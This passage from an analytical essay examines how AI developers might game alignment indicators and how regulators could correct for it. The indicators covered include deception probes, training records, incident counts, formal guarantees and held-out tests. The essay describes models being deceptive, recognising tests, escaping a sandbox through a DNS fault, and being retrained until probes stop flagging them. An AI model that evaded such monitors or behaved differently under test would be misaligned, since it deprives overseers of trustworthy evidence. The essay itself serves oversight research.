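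The main objection to relying on probes is that they too become targets once developers use them in training. Suppose that 30 of 100 versions of a model tend to deceive, and a probe flags 24 of them and no others. If the developer discards those 24, 6 of the remaining 76 versions (8 per cent) are deceptive. Suppose the developer instead retrains the 24 until the probe no longer flags them, and this stops half of them from deceiving but only changes the internal activity of the rest. All 100 versions will then pass, and 18 of them will be deceptive.

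Retraining was worth doing because it reduced the number of deceptive versions from 30 to 18. But when the probe finds no deception, the chance that the model is deceptive is now 18 per cent instead of 8 per cent. Developers have good reasons to use such measurements both to check models and to improve them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has agreed to use its tools at OpenAI to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A clean result from these tools will be less reassuring the more Goodfire's findings have shaped the model's training.

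Gaming a probe takes more engineering than letting a grader read text, so it is less likely to happen by accident. A small team at a large developer might still manage it in only a few months. Probes can stay accurate when training changes only a model's wording and manner, for example by making its reasoning look better. But they are vulnerable to training that uses their readings, and even retraining that isn't meant to game them can make them inaccurate.

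### Training records and embedded evaluators

An auditor can directly observe how a developer adapts by examining its records, which include training data, graders, checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model) and test results. For example, a complete log of test runs would show whether the developer had submitted only its best result.

In the worked example with a reward of 1, differences in gaming lowered the slope of safety on the indicator from 0.80 to 0.50. An auditor who could measure each developer's gaming exactly could subtract it from the score and restore the slope to 0.80. If the records accounted for two-thirds of the variation in gaming, they would raise the slope to 0.67.

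Much of this material never leaves the company, so outsiders have to examine it there. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November for a first phase.

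Some of this work examines adaptation directly. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI. They will ask, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints and monitoring records. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to raw chains of thought and many transcripts from training and testing.

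The access falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

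MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. In thezvi's view, the most important omission is that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but they also know better than most people what an outsider might miss.

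The restrictions matter because a developer can adapt in places the evaluators don't look. METR's first assessment concentrates on one training run, and an assessment with that scope could miss test-specific training that a company did in a smaller run afterwards. Important decisions may also leave no record, and Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

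Even with unlimited access, evaluators would have far more material than they could read. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers," according to Mother Jones. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who depend on AI systems also need some assurance that those systems are aligned.

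Records also don't show what a training step achieved. If a company trained its model on 5,000 scenarios about respecting access limits, only an experiment could show whether the model learned to respect limits or to recognise that sort of scenario. An evaluator who has the records at least knows which experiment to run.

Finally, a company could falsify the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes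 its systems.

Large-scale falsification would still be difficult and risky. It would require the cooperation of many employees, any of whom might report it, and could expose the company to prosecution or lawsuits. OpenAI has recommended storing transcripts of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter, which would make falsification harder still. Keeping fewer records would be much easier. Training records are therefore informative about any adaptation that leaves a trace where evaluators can look, including adaptations that would invalidate a behavioural test.

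### Incidents after release

Counting incidents does not require assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A developer cannot reduce the number of real incidents by training its model to recognise tests.

The count is a poor guide to recent changes, however, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a developer's models cause two a year on average, and a change in training doubles the rate to four. Even with perfect reporting, there is a 24 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer in the next year, and by the end of that year the developer will probably have replaced the model.

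Imperfect reporting is a bigger problem. Suppose incidents are spread evenly over a company's models, and the company detects 40 by monitoring all of them. If it monitored half as much, it would detect about 20. Based on OpenAI's estimate of how much computing monitoring takes, it would also save computing equal to 10 per cent of what its models normally use. Most gaming costs the developer something, but this kind would save money, as dropping soft checks did for mortgage lenders.

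Legal consequences may strengthen the temptation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure is an allegation, and it can't be compared with other companies' figures unless they looked equally hard for incidents and used the same definition. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, so it will probably detect more incidents than before even if its models become safer.

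Incident counts remain reliable under any adaptation that affects only how a model behaves in tests, but not when a developer changes how it monitors, classifies or reports incidents, unless someone other than the developer can detect them. A company that expects each recorded incident to become evidence against it has a reason to look less hard for incidents or to classify more of them as harmless.

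### Formal guarantees

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. If the proof is valid and the assumptions are true, the system has the property, whatever the developer's motives. Others can check the proof, often by computer, so a developer can't fake it the way it might fake a test result.

Researchers can currently prove very little of what regulators care about. They can prove narrow facts about small neural networks, such as that tiny changes to the pixels of a particular image will not change how the network labels it. They cannot prove that a large language model will not deceive its users, because the model is too large for current methods and no mathematical definition of deception covers ordinary conversation.

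Engineers can more easily prove things about the software around a model, such as a program that restricts its access to files. Such a proof would still hold after the developer retrained the model, because it is not about how the model behaves. But it would depend on other assumptions. For example, if a proof that OpenAI's sandbox software worked correctly had assumed that the DNS settings were right, it would not have ruled out the DNS fault that let the company's model reach the internet in September.

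Developers are aiming for something less demanding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult. For now, much of the evidence in a safety case has to come from tests and monitoring, so the argument can be no more structural than they are.

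A developer could also game a requirement for proofs by proving something easy, such as that a model can't delete files from one folder, and leaving everything else the model can do out of the proof. A formal guarantee holds under any adaptation that respects its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the property is worth guaranteeing.

### The contrast with training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under the special rules for systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. This total is very hard to fake, but it doesn't indicate alignment, since a well-behaved model and a treacherous one could use the same amount of computing. Making an indicator hard to fake is therefore a separate problem from making sure it measures alignment.

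Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. To reach the threshold, a developer would need about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days, which would cost about $14 million. The developer could not easily hide this, because the chip supplier, the data centre and its engineers would all have evidence of the work.

But the relation between training compute and risk changes as developers find better methods. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halved each year, a model that first required 10^25 operations would need only 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, far below the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart argue that forecasting capabilities also requires tracking changes in architecture, data quality and training methods. Developers have a reason to train more efficiently even if they aren't trying to avoid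 regulation, because it saves money. M3 failed in the same way after 1971, when it was still counted accurately but no longer meant what it had before.

Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, as a better basis for shared limits. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 40 to 47 per cent. Perplexity reflects improvements in training efficiency, which a count of operations does not.

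Perplexity mostly measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capabilities without lowering perplexity, and that developers use different test data.

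A model's perplexity would also be easier to fake than its training compute. Under a limit on capability, developers would want their models to predict the test data badly, which is easy to arrange. For example, a company could leave material resembling the test data out of its training set.

### How the candidates compare

Formal guarantees come closest to being structural, but they cover too little to be a general measure of alignment. Of the indicators that regulators could use more widely now, incident counts come closest if people outside the company can detect the incidents. They are the only ones that measure behaviour in use. Training records come next. They don't measure safety directly, but an evaluator can use them to find out whether a company has trained on a test, shown a model's reasoning to its graders or used a probe as a target. Without that information, it is hard to know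 how far to trust the other indicators.

| Candidate | Cheap way to look better without being safer | Rough cost to a large developer | Adaptations it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Train on similar scenarios or submit the best of several versions | A few weeks' work | Training that changes behaviour everywhere |
| Written reasoning | Let graders reward reasoning that looks good | Almost nothing | Training that rewards only outcomes, if the model still needs to write out its reasoning |
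| Internal activity | Retrain the model until probes stop flagging it | Perhaps a few months for a small team | Changes to wording and manner |
| Training records | Record less, or adapt outside the evaluators' scope | Low for omission, high for falsification | Any that leave a trace evaluators can examine |
| Incident counts | Monitor less or classify incidents more leniently | Negative, since less monitoring saves money | Any that affect only behaviour in tests |
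| Formal guarantees | Prove an unimportant property or assume too much | Low for a trivial property | Any that respect the assumptions of the proof |
| Training compute (for contrast) | Reach the same capability with less computing | Often negative, since efficiency saves money | Attempts to misreport the amount, but not changes in training methods |

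## How can a regulator use an indicator that is not structural?

A regulator that must decide now can't wait for a structural indicator, but it can try to correct for how an imperfect one will change. It can predict how developers will game a rule and allow for this from the start, or it can wait until they have adapted and then re-estimate the relation between scores and safety. It can also introduce consequences gradually, or keep checking the indicator and drop it when it stops working.

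### Allowing for gaming in advance

Goodhart helped work out a statistical correction for his law nearly fifty years after he proposed it. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who has unmanipulated data about one group of people. She wants to publish a formula that predicts outcomes for a second group, whose members will know the formula and want a high prediction.

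The regulator begins with a candidate formula and works out how much each person in the old data would have gamed it. She then alters the data to reflect that gaming and measures the formula's errors on the altered data. She repeats this for other candidates and chooses the one with the smallest errors. An ordinary regression would instead measure every candidate's errors on the original data, which nobody had gamed.

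The simplest case has quadratic costs. Suppose that adding *a* points to an indicator by gaming costs ca²/2, and that the formula multiplies the indicator by a slope β. Gaming then raises a person's prediction by βa, so the best choice is a = β/c, and the prediction ends up too high by

β × β/c = β²/c

If *c* is 1 and the slope is 0.8, everyone adds 0.8 points and every prediction is 0.64 too high. Halving the slope reduces the error by three-quarters, to 0.16, because people game the indicator less and each point they add raises the prediction by less. With several indicators, the total error is the sum of the squared slopes divided by *c*.

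Ridge regression, an existing statistical method, fits the data as closely as possible while keeping the sum of squared slopes below some limit *t*. Statisticians usually use it to stop a formula from fitting chance patterns in the old data, but Hennessy and Goodhart show that it also limits the error from gaming to t/c. A statistician who knows *c* can do better by leaving the slopes alone and subtracting the error from the intercept. This works because everyone games by the same amount, as in the version of the worked example where all developers had equal gaming ability.

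If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate the indicator, the statistician has to change the slope instead. Suppose the honest slope is 0.8, *c* is 4 and a company's true value is 10, so its prediction should be 8. If she publishes a slope of 0.8, the company will report 12 and get a prediction of 9.6. If she publishes 0.683, it will report about 11.7 and get 8. She therefore needs to know what form the costs take as well as how large they are.

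Cross-validation, the usual check on a formula, fits the formula to one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that it doesn't detect the error from gaming. Both parts of the data come from the old regime, so a regulator's rule could pass every standard test and still be badly wrong once it took effect.

A successful correction also doesn't stop the gaming. Once the statistician subtracts 0.64 from everyone's prediction, anyone who stops gaming will get a prediction that is too low. People therefore keep spending resources on gaming that gains them nothing. Spreading the weight over several indicators reduces this waste. If one formula relies entirely on test A and another relies equally heavily on test B, averaging the formulas cuts the total waste in half.

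### A field test in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a similar method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Lenders there use phone records to decide how much people can borrow, and many borrowers have learned to get larger loans by changing how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to how an app classified them.

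The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. In later weeks they offered randomly chosen rewards for changing a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent, and estimated the cost of changing that behaviour from the size of the response. They also held focus groups to find the most effective tricks, and discussed ways of changing each behaviour with the participants, who might otherwise have taken much longer to discover them. Outgoing texts were cheaper to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communications cheaper than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to game the app as people at the 10th.

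Finally, the researchers offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for instance, high earners. They randomly assigned people to an ordinary formula or to one that accounted for gaming, and showed the formula to only some of them. High earners in the original data sent fewer texts, so the ordinary formula deducted 0.40 US cents for each text sent. The formula that accounted for gaming deducted only 0.11 cents, because texting habits are easy to change.

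| Typical error in the payment, averaged over income, intelligence and phone activity | Ordinary formula | Formula that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, no reward | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward offered, formula published | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Publishing the ordinary formula increased its error by 23 per cent. The published formula that allowed for gaming had an error only 8 per cent larger than that of the secret ordinary formula. This is useful for a regulator that has to publish its rules, because allowing for gaming cut the increase in error by about two-thirds.

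The method limited the damage from gaming but did not produce a good measure. The typical error was larger than the average payment, which was only about $3. Phone use had explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income to begin with. The researchers' model predicted errors of $4.34 and $3.85 for the published formulas. It correctly predicted which formula would do better but underestimated both errors.

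A more basic limitation for AI is that the model treats every change in behaviour as gaming. Björkegren and colleagues deliberately left out behaviours that affect the outcome itself, such as studying for an exam. They say that others could extend the method to such behaviours, but a regulator would then have to estimate the cost of improvement as well as the cost of gaming.

### Who could measure developers' gaming costs?

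An independent laboratory could run a similar experiment on an AI model that its developer has released for others to modify. It would give a team a fixed budget to raise the model's score on an alignment test as far as possible without improving its behaviour outside the test. Repeating this with different budgets would show how quickly the cost of gaming rises. However, the laboratory would need a way to check the model's behaviour outside the test, and a large developer might be able to game the test for far less money. One team's costs also wouldn't show how much gaming ability varies between developers, the variation that made the indicator less informative in the worked example.

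Developers know best how easily they can game a test, but they have a reason to hide it. The Kenyan participants revealed how easily they could game an indicator because they earned money for every extra text. A company in a regulator's trial would know that the results would influence a rule worth far more to it than any reward in the trial. If the company was good at gaming a test, it would have a reason to barely do so during the trial, so that the regulator would think the test was hard to game and give it a lot of weight. Evaluators with access to the company's training records would be better able to find out what it could do.

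A survey would be cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers were generally too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. A regulator could ask engineers who have worked at AI companies to rank alignment tests by how easy they are to game, then give less weight to the easiest. Such a survey might be less accurate, because far fewer people have trained a frontier model than have used a phone.

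Even rough estimates of gaming costs may be much better than none. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the average squared error was about 3,961 for an ordinary formula and 1.9 for one that used the correct gaming costs. When they set the estimated costs at twice the true ones and ignored interactions between behaviours, the error was 10.8. They chose this simulation to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, so the gap will usually be smaller.

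### Re-estimating the relation

A regulator that can't predict how developers will respond could wait until they have adapted, then fit a new line to the new data. Many companies do this with their own scoring systems, such as spam filters. But developers will then adapt to the new line, which may make it wrong too.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, analyses this process. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about. In repeated risk minimization, someone fits a rule, uses it, collects the resulting data and fits the rule again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles on a single stable rule if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the rule. A stable rule is already the best fit to the data it produces, so refitting leaves it unchanged. If any of the conditions fails,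 they can construct an example in which the process never settles.

The worked example shows why the strength of the response matters. Suppose the regulator credits a developer with *b* points of safety for each point on the indicator, and a credited point is worth λ to the developer. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Lucas's equations.) The reward for each indicator point is then w = λb, so after developers have adapted, the slope of safety on the indicator is

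new slope = 1/(1.25 + 0.75λ²b²)

The regulator starts with the old slope of 0.80 and adopts each new slope as its next *b*.

| | Low stakes (λ = 1) | High stakes (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original slope | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one re-estimate | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| After two | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| After three | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| After four | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Eventually | 0.64 | Alternates between 0.64 and 0.16 |

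The estimates settle quickly when the stakes are low, but they cycle when the stakes are high (in this example, once λ exceeds about 3.2). A large credit causes so much gaming that scores become nearly uninformative, so the regulator cuts the credit. Developers then have little reason to game, scores become informative again, and the regulator raises the credit. Whenever the regulator applies the 0.64 slope, its average squared error is about 2.2, even if it gets the intercept right. If it ignored the scores and assumed that every system had average safety, the error would be 1.

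When λ is 4, a stable rule exists with a slope of about 0.36, and the regulator can reach it by changing the rule more cautiously. If it moves only halfway to each new estimate, *b* goes from 0.80 to 0.46 and then to 0.36. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove more generally that using data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one makes the process settle in a wider range of problems. But it can still be slow. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, re-estimating from the latest data alone produced a cycle, while using all past data took more than a thousand published rules to get close to a stable one.

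A stable rule isn't necessarily the best one either. When λ is 1, the regulator's predictions are most accurate if it sets *b* at about 0.57, a little below the stable slope of 0.64, because giving scores less weight discourages some gaming. But the data it then collects will have a slope of 0.67, so developers that score well will argue, correctly, that the regulator is giving their scores less weight than the evidence supports. If the regulator responds by raising *b*, developers will game more and the scores will become less informative. Frankel and Kartik concluded from a similar model that whoever uses the score should commit in advance to a rule that will look inefficient afterwards.

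All of this assumes that the regulator can observe real safety after each round. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) draws on prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of reliable outcomes with many cases whose outcomes are unrecorded. A regulator might use this method if it had investigated a few models thoroughly and had test scores for hundreds. But it would need some reliable outcomes in every round. And with only about five developers, the typical error in the slope would be roughly 0.3, much larger than the movements between 0.58 and 0.67 that the regulator was trying to follow.

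### Changing the rules in small steps

A regulator could also attach small consequences to an indicator, see how developers respond, and increase the consequences if the results are good. Economists have studied when small policy changes are safe from the Lucas critique. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) separates the effects of a change in monetary policy into two parts. Direct effects occur if people think the central bank is still following the same general policy. Expectations-formation effects, which Lucas warned about, arise if people conclude that the policy itself has changed.

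Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effects are well within their normal range of variation, and they treat about two standard deviations as the danger point. Such an intervention gives people no particular reason to think the regime has changed, so estimates from the old data should remain reliable. Leeper and Zha found that many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but still large enough to matter. Harrison (2014) recommends the same test for simulations of central bank announcements about future interest rates.

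How long a change lasts can matter more than its size. Suppose an agency's monthly number of inspections varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10, so that its total over 16 months has a standard deviation of 40. Twenty extra inspections in a single month would raise the total by only half a standard deviation, and companies would probably ignore it. Eight extra inspections every month would add 128, or 3.2 standard deviations, and companies would reasonably conclude that the agency had become stricter. Leeper and Zha found that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to make the old estimates fail than a large but brief one.

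This is awkward for a regulator that plans to move in small steps, because a series of small steps in the same direction is a persistent change. If developers expect the consequences to grow, they may prepare for the final rule as soon as they see the first step. Even a modest-looking fee discount for good alignment scores will draw a large response if most developers see it as the start of a licensing system.

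Small steps also reveal some effects better than others. In the worked example, a reward of 0.2 raises the average score by 0.3 and average safety by 0.1, and a reward of 1 has five times these effects. But the loss of information depends on the square of the reward. The slope falls from 0.80 to 0.78 when the reward is 0.2, and to 0.50 when it is 1. A regulator could therefore run a successful trial, find that scores were almost as informative as before, and be quite wrong about what would happen at full scale. A small trial could also mislead if gaming required a large initial investment that was worth making only when the stakes were high.

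In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us about Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) show that economists can sometimes predict the effects of a new rule using only evidence from the old one, even if the new policy isn't modest. Suppose a new rule would raise interest rates by one point this year and half a point next year. If households care only about what rates they expect, and not why, they will respond the same way to surprise announcements that produce the same expected rates. Economists who have measured the effects of a surprise increase this year, and of news this year about an increase next year, can then predict the new rule's effects by adding the two together in the right proportions.

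McKay and Wolf applied this to five alternative rules for American monetary policy, using only two existing measures of policy surprises. They could approximate four of the rules quite accurately, but not the fifth, a fixed interest rate.

McKay and Wolf's method depends on two conditions. People must respond only to policy's current and expected future settings, and their responses must be linear, so that doubling a change doubles its effect. An AI regulator could try to meet the first condition by varying the reward for good scores in different ways, such as a temporary increase in one year and an increase announced a year ahead in another. The condition would fail if developers drew conclusions from the rule itself, for instance by taking a strict new rule as a sign that the regulator had discovered a serious danger. McKay and Wolf acknowledge a similar failure in models where the public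 and the policymaker have different information, including one of Lucas's own.

Linearity is probably the harder condition to meet. A pass mark isn't linear, because it matters most to developers close to it. McKay and Wolf also caution that their method is less suitable for policies that change the economy's long-run state, such as a new inflation target. Replacing disclosure rules with a licensing system would probably be such a change. Gradual trials are therefore more useful for adjusting an existing rule, such as the size of a penalty, than for deciding whether to introduce a pass mark.

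### Watching for decay

A regulator can also accept that its indicator will get worse and try to notice when this happens. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, propose that oversight bodies continually review whether their measures still track what they are supposed to. They list four warning signs:

- scores suddenly reach the maximum
- the best systems' scores move closer together
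- scores improve but real-world outcomes don't
- test material turns up in training data

Most of these signs are ambiguous. Scores can reach the maximum because models have really improved. Scores may move closer together when developers all aim for the same pass mark, but in the worked example gaming spread them out. Test material in training data shows that a model could have memorised the answers, but doesn't prove that it did. A gap between scores and outcomes is the most direct evidence, but detecting it requires data on outcomes.

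A held-out measure, which has no consequences attached and no role in training, can partly replace those data. The federal tests that exposed Kentucky's inflated school results were a measure of this kind. Suppose the regulator in the worked example has a held-out measure as accurate as the indicator originally was, with errors unrelated to the indicator's. When the reward is 1, the indicator rises by 1.5 on average and the held-out measure by 0.5, so the regulator can tell that only a third of the apparent gain is real. The slope of the held-out measure on the indicator is 0.50, the same as that of real safety, so the regulator can re-estimate its line without observing safety directly.

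The result depends on the two measures not sharing errors. If models can recognise both as tests, the held-out measure will make the indicator look better than it is. Suppose recognising tests adds the same amount to a model's score on both measures, and that this amount has a variance of 0.5 across models. The regulator will estimate a slope of 0.60 when the true one is 0.40. So if the indicator comes from staged scenarios, a second set of staged scenarios is a poor held-out measure. Records of what models do in ordinary use would be better, if the developer didn't train on them.

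A common objection is that a held-out measure stops being held out once the regulator acts on it. If a company loses its licence when its held-out result is much worse than its official score, the company will try to raise the held-out result.

The regulator can reduce this problem by using the held-out measure to judge the test, not the developers. If the two measures diverge across the industry, the regulator would replace the test for everyone and take no action against any particular developer. Each developer would then have less to gain from improving its own held-out result. But with only five or so large developers, each one still has some influence on the decision, and those that do well on the current test will want to keep it. A safer method is to prepare several held-out measures, use each one once, and then publish or discard it. This would be expensive, since each new measure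 needs its own scenarios or data.

Small numbers also make the results hard to interpret. With five developers, the gap of 1.0 between the average gains on the two measures would have a standard error of about 0.6, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. It therefore matters what happens to a test after an inconclusive check. Gasser and his co-authors recommend sunset clauses, under which a test expires on a fixed date unless someone has shown that it still works. Without such a clause, a bad test will survive every inconclusive check. But the clause will sometimes remove a good test too, so the regulator needs a replacement ready.

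Sunset clauses can also make gaming less profitable. The $5 million faking tool in the earlier example was worth building only if the developer could use it on two models. If the test expires before the second model is ready, the developer won't build the tool unless it expects the tool to work on the next test too. Real improvements are more likely to keep their value, because a safer model should do well on any reasonable test. Short-lived tests therefore favour improvement over gaming, as long as each new test differs enough from the last.

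Planning revisions in advance has some precedent. Gasser and his co-authors cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices that use AI, which calls for a plan setting out how a device will change after release and how the changes will be validated. A sunset clause would apply the same discipline to the regulator's own test rather than to the device.

The regulator may not be the best judge of whether to renew the test. Like the central banks Goodhart described, an agency that has reported rising alignment scores for three years will be reluctant to admit that the scores meant little. Gasser and his co-authors recommend periodic independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives. An insurer that pays for the harm AI systems cause, for example, would lose money by trusting a test that no longer worked.
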